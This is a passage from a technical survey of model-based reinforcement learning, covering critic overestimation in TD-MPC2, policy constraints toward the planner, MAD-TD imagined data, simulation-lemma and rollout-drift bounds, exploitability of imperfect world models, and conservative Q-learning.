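The offline agents did worse on many tasks, and the Tandem agent was usually the weakest. It trained on the same data in the same order as the Active agent, so its results can't be due to poorer data or a different training order.

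In one task, the agent must move a ball through a maze from the top left corner to the bottom right. Only the Active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues counted how often the dataset contained each place along the agents' final paths. The median count was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent, although all three had learned from the same recordings. The offline agents first went the wrong way in familiar parts of the maze. They then reached places with little data, where the world model's predictions were also poor. At one such place, the Passive agent's world model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when it was actually far away.

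Chen and colleagues explain that each agent's policy exploits different errors in its world model. The Active agent's data correct the errors its own policy runs into, but a policy with different starting weights develops differently and runs into errors those data do not cover. In a test with a single random seed, even a small change to the Tandem agent's starting weights eventually made a large difference to its performance.

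Similarly, the offline agents' critics predicted high returns at the start of test episodes that earned little, and their errors stayed well above the Active agent's throughout training. These error measurements are rough because they compare each estimate with the return from a single episode. On a pick-and-place task, even the Active agent's error was larger than the true value, so live experience had not made its critic accurate there.

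To separate the effects of the world model and the policy, Chen and colleagues trained another Tandem agent with a copy of the Active agent's world model at every step. Only its initial actor and critic differed. This agent nearly matched the Active agent on a hopping task but did much worse on a task with a four-legged robot. A Passive agent that used the Active agent's final world model throughout training also did worse than the Active agent.

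Sharing a world model that live experience keeps correcting therefore helps on some tasks, but it does not fully protect an actor and critic that were not used to collect the data. The experiment doesn't show whether the actor or the critic contributed more to the problem, since both started from new weights.

### How much new experience is enough

Chen and colleagues then let the Passive agent add some of its own experience. Adding 2,000 steps for every 20,000 steps of training, or 10 per cent, was enough to bring its performance back to the Active agent's level. With 1 per cent, the results fluctuated on some tasks and were sometimes worse than with no new data.

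Under an adaptive schedule, the agent ran four test episodes every 5,000 steps. If the world model's error on these episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on the dataset, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This worked about as well as the 10 per cent schedule but added data equal to only 5.67 per cent of the original dataset on average. The amount ranged from nothing on two tasks to 20.3 per cent on a reaching task with image input.

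These percentages leave out the test episodes that triggered the collection. The agent runs four test episodes at every check. Where an episode lasts 500 steps, each check takes 2,000 steps, as many as the agent then adds to its data. The result shows that a small amount of well-timed data can repair an offline agent, but finding the right times took far more interaction than 6 per cent.

More varied recordings can partly replace an agent's own experience. Passive agents trained only on the second half of the Active agent's data, which contained mostly skilled behaviour, did worse than those trained on an equally large mixture from both halves. Chen and colleagues also tried data from an agent that sought out situations where its models' predictions differed. Passive agents usually learned well from these data, but on hard tasks the data contained too little behaviour relevant to the goal.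 Adding the task reward to the exploration reward gave better results on a difficult running task.

### Errors that a good planner avoids

The Active agent acts with the same policy that its critic evaluates. In TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, the planner instead chooses the actions in the real environment, while the critic's training target, as in TD-MPC, uses the policy network's choice of next action. If the planner rarely takes that action, the target depends on a value that new data seldom correct.

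Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the resulting errors. They ran TD-MPC2's policy network without the planner for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted return with the critic's estimate at the starting states. The critic's estimate was too high by:

- 15 per cent on Hopper-Stand, where an action consists of four numbers;
- 231 per cent on Dog-Trot;
- 746 per cent on a task in which a humanoid robot walks up and down slopes;
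- 2,159 per cent on a humanoid running task.

On the last task, a policy that really earned 10 would have an estimated value of about 226. Each action in both humanoid tasks consists of 61 numbers, so a dataset can cover only a tiny share of the possible actions. Lin and colleagues measured the error at the starting states because bootstrapping accumulates errors there, making the problem easier to see than in an average over all recorded states.

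A graph of six states illustrates why live experience fails to correct the critic's errors. Two of the states end the episode, and the critic overrates the worse one. All rewards are known, and the planner adds the next reward to the critic's value for what follows. In an invented example, the good ending is worth 10 and the critic values it correctly, but the bad ending is worth 0 and the critic values it at 12.

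When the agent starts on the left, the route to the good ending collects an extra reward of 3. The planner compares 3 + 10 = 13 with 12 and always chooses the good ending. The agent does as well as possible, but it never visits the bad ending, so the critic's value of 12 for that ending is not corrected. When the agent starts on the right, neither route has an extra reward. The planner compares 10 with 12 and chooses the bad ending, where the agent earns nothing.

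An agent that went to the state with the highest value would have reached the bad ending in its first episode from the left and corrected the critic there. The planner chooses better actions, which delays the correction. In the graph, a single episode from the right is enough to correct the critic. In TD-MPC2, however, the policy network keeps changing, and the critic's errors at the actions this network selects enter the targets for many other states while the planner collects its data elsewhere.

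Lin and colleagues argue that this problem can also feed on itself. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest difference in value between the planner and the policy in training round $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ the critic's largest error. Leaving out the terms for model errors and imperfect search, they prove that

$$\delta_k \le A\,\delta_{k-1} + B\,\epsilon_{k-1}, \qquad A = \frac{1+\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}, \qquad B = \frac{2(\gamma+\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)}.$$

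With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of three steps, $A$ is about 66, so the bound soon exceeds any possible return. The bound allows the gap to grow but does not show that the gap will grow.

Their measurements are stronger evidence. On the humanoid running task, the critic's error grew almost steadily over 2 million steps when the planner looked one step ahead. With a three-step horizon, the error grew faster at first and then slowed, and the agent ended up performing better. TD-MPC2 can still succeed on easier tasks despite its critic's errors. A bound on planning with a terminal value suggests this may be partly because the planner also uses predicted rewards before the last step, so it depends less on the critic than a policy that only follows the critic's values.

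### Keeping the policy near the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy changes how the policy network learns and leaves the planner free to explore. For each recorded step, the agent also stores $\mu$, the probability distribution over actions that the planner arrived at. The policy then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\big].$$

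The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps the policy somewhat random. The third is new and favours actions the planner was likely to take. This constraint starts only after the critic's values pass a small threshold, because starting it earlier sometimes left the agent stuck with poor behaviour.

When the policy is closer to the planner, the critic's targets contain fewer actions the agent has never tried. Overestimation fell considerably on all four tasks. Performance more than doubled on average on HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated humanoid. It improved slightly on seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks, mostly those with the dog.

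Lin and colleagues also dropped the critic from the policy's training on two tasks and had the policy only imitate the planner. This version did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit on those tasks came from keeping the policy close to recorded actions. The critic still mattered, because the planner used it to score plans.

Other agents also try to bring the policy network's actions closer to the planner's. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) presents a family of methods in which TD-MPC2 is the case with no pull towards the planner. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its method of training the policy leaves a smaller difference between the executed actions and the policy network's actions.

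Later results show that closing this gap does not solve every task. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) compared TD-MPC2 and Lin and colleagues' method with their own extension, PL-MPC, on 13 HumanoidBench tasks. PL-MPC includes more recorded rewards in the critic's targets before bootstrapping, lowers a plan's final value when several critics disagree, and has the policy imitate successful episodes more strongly. The table gives average returns for five of the tasks and the mean across all 13.

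| Task | TD-MPC2 | With policy constraint | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Slide | 210 ± 39 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 |
| Sit-hard | 744 ± 165 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |
| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Balance-hard | 102 ± 17 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |
| Mean of 13 tasks | 362 | 674 | 702 |

The policy constraint accounts for most of the improvement over TD-MPC2, but it made no difference on Balance-hard, where the robot stands on a board with a moving pivot. PL-MPC did much better there and on Hurdle, though its results varied widely between runs, and it did worse on Run and Sit-hard. Because PL-MPC changes three things at once, these figures alone do not show how much of the gain came from a more accurate critic.

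### Whose value the critic estimates

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement on Dog Run. They found that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training but underestimated them by the end, and that the errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had found on Dog-Trot.

The next test of the critic used a stronger policy from BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy network learns by imitating the planner. On Dog Run, BMPC's policy scored 670 without a planner, compared with 89 for TD-MPC2's. When BMPC's policy controlled the dog, TD-MPC2's critic underestimated the returns. A TD-MPC2 critic trained without the planner underestimated them much more and gave nearly the same value for every episode, probably because its training data included no actions that lead to high returns.

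Such underestimation is compatible with Lin and colleagues' findings, because a critic's error depends on whose return one compares it with. TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return from taking a given action and then following TD-MPC2's own policy. If $\hat V$ is its estimate, $V^\pi$ the true value of that policy and $V^\sigma$ the true value of a stronger one, then

$$\hat V - V^\sigma = (\hat V - V^\pi) - (V^\sigma - V^\pi).$$

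For example, suppose the policy earns 50 from some state, the planner earns 90 and a stronger policy earns 120. A critic's estimate of 80 is 60 per cent too high for the policy, 11 per cent too low for the planner and 33 per cent too low for the stronger policy. A critic with no errors would give 50 and would underestimate the stronger policy by even more.

A percentage error can become huge when the policy earns almost nothing. In Spieler and Behnke's tests on the humanoid running task, TD-MPC2 scored 136 with its planner but only 8 with the policy alone. A critic that predicted the planner's score exactly would therefore overestimate the policy's score by 1,600 per cent. These scores are undiscounted and come from other training runs, so they can't be combined directly with Lin and colleagues' figure. The error still matters for training, because the critic's targets are calculated as if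 the policy will choose the next action.

The choice of policy explains the results with BMPC's policy more easily than it explains the change during TD-MPC2's own training. If Spieler and Behnke measured that change in episodes where the planner chose the actions, the planner's higher returns could have made the critic's estimates look too low. On Dog Run, the planner scored 358 and the policy 89. Another possible cause is that TD-MPC2 uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets, which pushes values down. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than steady overestimation.

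Underestimating a stronger policy is also harmful. The planner may reject a good plan because the critic undervalues its final state, as the agent in the opening example rejects action B. The critic trained with the planner underestimated BMPC's policy less than the critic trained without the planner. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to the planner's many random samples, which help the agent discover better actions.

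BMPC's episodes with larger value errors also tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.66 when the agent used its usual planner. This does not establish that the critic caused the poor results, because if the dog falls for some other reason, its return drops and the critic's earlier estimate turns out to be too high.

### Correcting actions the agent did not take

A critic can be wrong about the current policy's actions even when the agent collects data with its policy rather than a planner. An online agent's dataset contains actions chosen by many earlier versions of its policy. The current policy may prefer a different action in an old state, and the agent may never return there to try it. The critic's targets still use its estimate of that action's value.

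In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the critic's error on a task in which a simulated dog has to walk. Their agent had no world model and used the lower of two critics' estimates to limit overestimation. They held back 5 per cent of the recorded steps as a test set. They also reset the simulator to the states in this set, let the current policy choose an action in each, and recorded what followed. The critic's error was larger on the held-back steps than on the training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions.

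Overestimation also increased with the number of training updates per real step, which Voelcker and colleagues set to 1, 8 or 16. The new data the agent kept collecting stopped the values from growing without limit, but it corrected severe early overestimates too slowly. Voelcker and colleagues note that researchers in online learning have mostly relied on exploration to correct such errors, and they conclude that exploration alone is not enough.

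For a critic that is linear in fixed features, they show how the difference between policies can make training unstable. Let $D_i$ record how often an earlier policy $i$ visited each state and action, $P$ the probabilities of the next states, $\Pi_i$ that policy's choices and $\Pi$ the current policy's. Stability depends on the matrix

$$\sum_i D_i(I-\gamma P\Pi) = \sum_i D_i(I-\gamma P\Pi_i) + \gamma\sum_i D_i P(\Pi_i-\Pi).$$

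Training is stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite. The first sum on the right is positive definite. The second is zero when the current policy matches the earlier ones, but when they differ it can cancel the first and make training unstable. A critic may still be stable despite this mismatch if it generalises well between actions.

MAD-TD addresses this by using a world model to simulate the missing actions. In each training batch, it replaces 5 per cent of the recorded steps with imagined ones. Each imagined step starts from the same real state as the step it replaces but uses the current policy's action, and the world model predicts the reward and the next latent. The critic learns from imagined steps as it does from real ones. Each rollout has only one step, so prediction errors cannot build up along it.

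On the dog walking task, the imagined data closed the gap between the critic's error on the current policy's actions and its error on held-back data, and the early overestimation disappeared. More training per real step left performance on the dog tasks the same or worse without imagined data, and the same or better with it.

The choice of actions mattered more than the extra data. When Voelcker and colleagues used random actions in the imagined steps, performance fell almost to the level reached with no imagined data. Smaller world models also helped less, so the quality of the predictions mattered too.

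Voelcker and colleagues argue that a learned world model can help correct a learned critic because the policy constantly searches for actions that the critic overrates, while the world model's errors do not depend on this search. But once the critic has learned from a reward that the world model predicted too high, the policy can exploit that error through the critic. The damage is limited because only a small share of the critic's training data is imagined.

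MAD-TD needs a world model that becomes accurate early enough to help, and Voelcker and colleagues caution that this may not happen in a completely new environment. On some simple tasks, their agent did worse than a method without imagined data, perhaps because its networks were larger than the tasks required. MAD-TD imagines new actions only in states the agent has already visited, but the next state may be unfamiliar. The critic's value for that state still enters the target, much like the values at the untrained endpoints of short rollouts.

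## What can be proved about avoiding exploitation

The measurements so far apply to particular agents and tasks. A theorem can cover every policy, including one that a search chose for its high score, if it uses the learned networks' largest error anywhere instead of their average error. Such theorems show how errors in the model and the critic combine, but most of their bounds are too loose to certify a real agent.

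### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the basic result, the "simulation lemma", in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*: if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are accurate enough, every policy gets nearly the same return in the model as in the real environment. They needed the lemma to decide when an exploring agent can rely on its model. Their agent counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and its model replaces all other states with a single state that has zero reward and no exit. Halving the tolerated error in value takes 16 times as many tries.

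Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form in common use today. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$, and that the model never assigns more than a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states. If an action always leads to state A, for example, and the model gives a 1 per cent chance of state B, the misplaced share is 0.01. A policy's real value $V$ and its value $\hat V$ in the model then satisfy

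$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With rewards of at most 1, it is also the highest possible value. The first term adds up one reward error per step. The second term contains the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can occur at any step and can change all later rewards.

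The table shows the bound for a model with perfect rewards that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Making the horizon ten times as long makes the simulation lemma's bound about 100 times as large. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound already allows an error almost as large as the whole range of values, and at 0.999 it allows an error ten times as large as that range.

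Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, or 200 per cent after 200 steps. They track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps, which is 37 per cent after 100 steps. Their bound is

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

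No better bound is possible from these quantities alone. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it holds a cup and nothing after dropping it. In reality it never drops the cup, but the model gives a 1 per cent chance of dropping it at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real value is 100 and the model's value is 50.3. The difference between the two values equals the bound.

Choosing a policy in the model doubles the possible loss, because the model may underestimate the truly best policy by the full bound and overestimate the chosen one by the same amount. With 1 per cent of the probability misplaced and a discount factor of 0.99, the chosen policy is guaranteed to lose no more than 99.5 of a possible 100.

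### Adding a critic after H steps

The simulation lemma assumes that the agent knows each policy's exact value in the model. A planner like TD-MPC's instead looks $H$ steps ahead and lets a critic estimate the rest. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the difference between the best possible return and the return of such a planner:

$$J^* - J^{\pi_H} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v\Big], \qquad C = \epsilon_m\Big(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\Big).$$

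Here $\epsilon_v$ is the critic's largest error relative to the best possible values, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's misplaced probability (called $\delta$ above), and $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from an imperfect search. $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the highest reward and the highest value the critic can return. The term $C$ grows with the horizon because each step adds at most $\epsilon_m$ to the chance that the imagined state is wrong.

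If $V_{\max}$ equals $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the sum simplifies, and the two error terms in the bracket become a weighted average:

$$C + \gamma^H\epsilon_v = \gamma^H\,\epsilon_v + (1-\gamma^H)\,\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\epsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The fraction on the right is the simulation lemma's bound on the value error that the model causes. A longer horizon moves weight from the critic's error to the model's error, so it helps only if the critic's error is larger than the model's. The next table compares two models, one that misplaces 0.05 per cent of the probability and one that misplaces 0.2 per cent. It uses a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of up to 1 and a critic error of 10.

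| Horizon | Critic's part | Model's part, more accurate model | Total | Model's part, less accurate model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 0.20 | 10.10 |
| 5 | 9.51 | 0.24 | 9.75 | 0.97 | 10.48 |
| 20 | 8.18 | 0.90 | 9.08 | 3.61 | 11.78 |
| 50 | 6.05 | 1.96 | 8.01 | 7.82 | 13.87 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 3.14 | 6.80 | 12.55 | 16.21 |

Break-even occurs when the model misplaces about 0.1 per cent. Sikchi and colleagues expect planning to help most when data are scarce, because they expect the critic to be weaker than the model in that case.

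The factor in front of the bracket needs a correction for most planners. Dividing by $1-\gamma^H$ suits an agent that carries out all $H$ planned actions before planning again. An agent that replans after every step can lose more, because it can postpone a good action forever. Suppose an agent can wait, which gives no reward, or start a job that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Starting is worth 100, and so is every state of the job. The agent plans two steps ahead with a perfect model, and its critic values the job's first state at 100.52 and everything else at 99.48. Starting now scores 99.49, but waiting one step and then starting scores 99.51. The agent therefore waits, plans again, gets the same two scores and never starts.

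An error of about half a per cent in the critic made this agent lose its entire return of 100, although the bound as printed allows a loss of only 51. In a deterministic environment, dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives a bound that also holds with replanning, and here it allows a loss of 102. With that factor, the total of 9.75 for five steps becomes 1,950, far above the highest possible value of 100. The table therefore shows the direction of the trade-off but provides no guarantee about the agent's return.

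Lin and colleagues adapt the bound to a critic like TD-MPC2's, which estimates the value of its own policy instead of the best possible value. If $\epsilon_k$ is the critic's largest error about that policy in training round $k$, then after many rounds the planner's loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_k\Big].$$

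The new fraction is large because a critic can be accurate about a poor policy, and because errors accumulate as training repeatedly uses imperfect values to improve the policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction multiplies the critic's error by about 19,800 before the discount $\gamma^H$ reduces it. With critic errors as large as those Lin and colleagues measured, the bound doesn't guarantee that TD-MPC2 will perform well, but that doesn't mean the agent will fail.

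### Bounds for imagined latents that drift

Misplaced probability is a poor measure of error for a latent world model. If a deterministic model predicts a vector that is even slightly wrong, it has placed all its probability on the wrong latent, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bounds above become useless. Distance-based bounds avoid this problem under the assumption that nearby latents have similar rewards and futures.

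Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive such a bound for a reward predictor that scores imagined latents. Let $\epsilon_F$ be the largest one-step error of the dynamics network and $L_F$ the most by which the network can multiply the distance between two latents in one step. If the rollout starts from a correct latent, the drift after $k$ steps is at most

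$$d_k \le \epsilon_F\,(1 + L_F + L_F^2 + \dots + L_F^{k-1}).$$

With a one-step error of 0.01, the drift after 50 steps is at most 0.1 if $L_F$ is 0.9, 0.5 if it is 1, and 11.6 if it is 1.1. The error in the predicted reward at step $k$ is at most $L_R d_k + \epsilon_R$, where $L_R$ limits how steeply the reward predictor can change between latents. Without discounting and with $L_F = 1$, the error in the total reward over $H$ steps is at most

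$$\frac{L_R\,\epsilon_F\,H(H-1)}{2} + \epsilon_R H.$$

If $L_R$ is 1 and both one-step errors are 0.01, this is 0.15 for five steps and 12.75 for 50. The part from drift grows with the square of the horizon, even though the reward predictor is accurate on correct latents.

Song and Cai's bound does not include a critic at the end, but the same argument extends to one. If the critic's slope is at most $L_V$ and its error on encoded latents is at most $\epsilon_V$, its error on the last imagined latent is at most $L_V d_H + \epsilon_V$. The first term bounds $V(z_H)-V(e_H)$ in the first section's formula, and the second bounds $V(e_H)-v$. The steeper the critic, the more value error a given drift can cause, and ordinary critic training does not keep the slope small between real latents and nearby unreal ones. The one-step error must also stay small for every action the search tries, not only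 for recorded ones.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for a policy that reacts to the imagined states and checks it on 525 small systems with known equations. The bound held in every system and was nearly exact in a few, but at the median it was about 65 times the real error. It also requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how strongly the dynamics and the policy respond to a change of state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi$ must stay below about 0.01, so the policy must be almost constant.

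All these bounds limit the size of an error but not its direction. *Biased Dreams* (2026) measured the direction in two versions of the latent dynamics model that Dreamer agents use. Rollouts without new observations systematically overestimated the rewards that the same actions earned in the simulator, while rollouts that received observations predicted the rewards accurately.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

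A planner can choose well with badly wrong values if they are in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its return under the model's dynamics $T'$, with the same rewards. The two are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

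$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The cup example needs only a second grip to show this. Suppose the robot never drops the cup with a firm grip and has a 1 per cent chance of dropping it at each step with a loose one. The learned model has the two grips the wrong way round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

| Policy | Real return | Return in the model |
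|---|---|---|
| Always use the firm grip | 100 | 50.3 |
| Always use the loose grip | 50.3 | 100 |

A planner that compares these policies in the model chooses the loose grip and earns half of what it could, although no transition probability in the model is wrong by more than one percentage point.

### Why reversals are hard to rule out

The first theorem concerns non-stationary policies, which may act differently at different time steps. For these policies, a reversed pair exists except in two uninteresting cases, when all policies earn the same in the world or when the model ranks them all exactly as reality does.

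The proof uses mixtures of policies, whose return is linear in the mixing probability. Suppose policies A, B, C and D earn 10, 8, 12 and 4 in reality. The model predicts the returns of C and D correctly but gives both A and B a return of 9, so it ties A and B but reverses no pair. Now suppose one agent follows A nine times out of ten and D otherwise, while another follows B nine times out of ten and C otherwise. In reality the first earns 9.4 and the second 8.4, but in the model they earn 8.5 and 9.3, so the model reverses their order.

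The second theorem covers stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy together with all its slight variations. At each policy, some direction of change in the action probabilities raises the return fastest. If this direction differs between reality and the model, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout a region, however small, the algebraic form of the return implies that they agree everywhere, and the two rankings are identical.

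Restricting the agent to good policies does not prevent reversals, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within some margin of the best. But if the margin is in real return, a reversal within the set lowers the real return by at most that margin. Training in the model can also improve the real return despite reversals, because a small step along the gradient of the model's return increases the real return whenever the gradients of the two returns are less than 90 degrees apart.

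A finite list of policies might seem safer because it contains no open set, and a guarantee of this kind does exist for errors in the reward function. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking by the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two sets of dynamics. They proved that, for almost any finite list of policies, some other reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by turning a strict preference into a tie.

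*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee fails for dynamics. Its counterexample has two states, with one rewarded action in each, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and the third does so in only one of the states. Whatever the transitions are, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns an amount strictly in between. Every model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so no model has a different but harmless ranking. Exploitation is impossible in this counterexample, although the paper presents it as showing that exploitation persists on finite lists of policies. The paper leaves open the general question of when a finite list is safe.

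### A safe horizon for large reversals

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines $\varepsilon$-exploitation, in which both differences in return must exceed $\varepsilon$. This requires the model's value errors for the two policies to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. It is therefore impossible when Lobel and Parr's bound is at most $\varepsilon$, which holds as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

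The right-hand side is the safe horizon. For a tolerance of 1 and a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, it is 11 steps. At an effective horizon of 11, the firm grip earns 11 and the loose grip 10, so with any longer horizon the gap between them would exceed the tolerance. A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which is 10 here. Planning ten times as far at the same tolerance therefore requires a model with about a hundredth of the error. An agent with the common discount factor of 0.99 would need a model that misplaces no more than about one part in 10,000 of the probability.

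The safe horizon limits the discount factor, so shortening the horizon changes the task. With an effective horizon of 11, a reward for reaching a door 40 steps away counts for 2 per cent of its full value, compared with 67 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent would have little reason to walk there.

A model beyond its safe horizon can still be harmless. The paper compares returns in a world with three states, where policies differ only in how often they take the first of two actions and the highest possible return is 10. One model misplaced up to 81 per cent of the probability, but its largest reversal was 0.66. Another misplaced less, up to 64 per cent, but had a larger reversal of 4.35. A third misplaced up to 14 per cent and produced no reversals, though the bound allowed one as large as 5.58.

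The definition also does not involve a search, so a pair of dynamics can be exploitable even when a planner loses nothing. Suppose three policies earn 10, 3 and 2 in reality and 10, 2 and 3 in the model. The pair is exploitable because the model reverses the order of the last two policies, but a planner that picks the best policy in the model still earns 10. The planner loses only if the policy it picks is worse in reality than one it rejected. The theorems do not show how often that happens, and they cover only finite sets of states and actions, which excludes continuous latents.

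They also leave out the critic. The definition compares a policy's exact return in the model with its exact return in reality, while a planner's score usually ends with an estimate from a separately learned critic. Using that score instead of the model's return would broaden the definition, but the proof for stationary policies would not carry over, because a neural network's estimate need not be the true return under any dynamics. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, exploitation in this formal sense became impossible, but their agents' scores still collapsed on five of nine datasets.

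## Conservative value estimates

A planner exploits a critic's errors only when they make a plan look too good, so if the critic has to be wrong about unfamiliar inputs, low estimates are safer than high ones. Researchers call the practice of keeping these estimates low conservatism, or pessimism. In the earlier example of plans that are all worth 10, the best familiar plan scored about 13.8 and the best unfamiliar one about 20.0. Subtracting 8 from every unfamiliar score lowers the best to about 12, and the planner then usually picks a familiar plan. But an unfamiliar plan truly worth 15 would now score only about 7.

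The best-known conservative methods date from 2020 and 2021. Their benchmark scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the methods. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, uses conservative Q-learning as the basis for agents that train offline and then continue training online.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual training. In the main version of conservative Q-learning (CQL), the critic minimises

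$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\pi_\beta$ the policy that collected it, $y$ the usual temporal-difference target and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest value at a state, so minimising it mostly lowers the value of the action the critic rates highest. The next term raises the values of the recorded actions. The squared error keeps values near their targets, but only for recorded actions.

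Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, each of which ends the episode. Half of the data use A, half use B and none use C, which the critic badly overrates. The last column shows the result with $\alpha = 1$ if the critic can set each value separately.

| Action | Share of data | True value | Critic without the penalty | Critic with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
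| B | 50% | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| C | 0% | 2 | 15 | below 5 and falling |

At first, C receives 99 per cent of the downward push. It has no target, so its value keeps falling, but more and more slowly, because its share of the push shrinks as its value falls. At a value of 5, it receives less than 1 per cent. The values of A and B settle where the penalty balances the squared error, and A correctly ends up with the highest value.

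This calculation does not use C's true value. If C were worth 12, its estimate would fall in the same way and the agent would miss the best action.

The penalty also distorts the value estimates of recorded actions. With $\alpha = 5$, A's lead over B shrinks from 2 to 0.34. With $\alpha = 1$ but B making up 90 per cent of the data, A's estimate drops to 7.6 and B's rises to 8.3, so the critic ranks the worse action higher even though the data contain both.

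### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on a policy's average value, and it does not apply to each action separately. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $V^\pi(s)$ its true value at state $s$. If the downward push falls on actions in the proportions in which $\pi$ chooses them, the learned values $\hat Q$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\hat Q(s,a) \;\le\; V^\pi(s) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in the dataset}.$$

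The proof assumes that the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, and that the data include every action at each of these states. The penalty must also outweigh sampling error, and the bound then holds with high probability. Without sampling error, any positive penalty weight $\alpha$ is enough.

If C is left out of the example, a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $e^{\hat Q}$ picks A 74 per cent of the time and B otherwise. The logarithm pushes down the value of each action in proportion to these probabilities. The critic's average estimate for this policy is 9.25, below the true value of 9.48. But the critic still overestimates B by 0.48, so a lower bound on the average does not protect a planner that searches for individual actions with inflated values.

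Without sampling error, each update lowers the policy's value by

$$\alpha\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},$$

which is 0.23 here. The sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. It is zero for a policy that copies the data and grows without limit as the policy favours actions that the data hardly contain.

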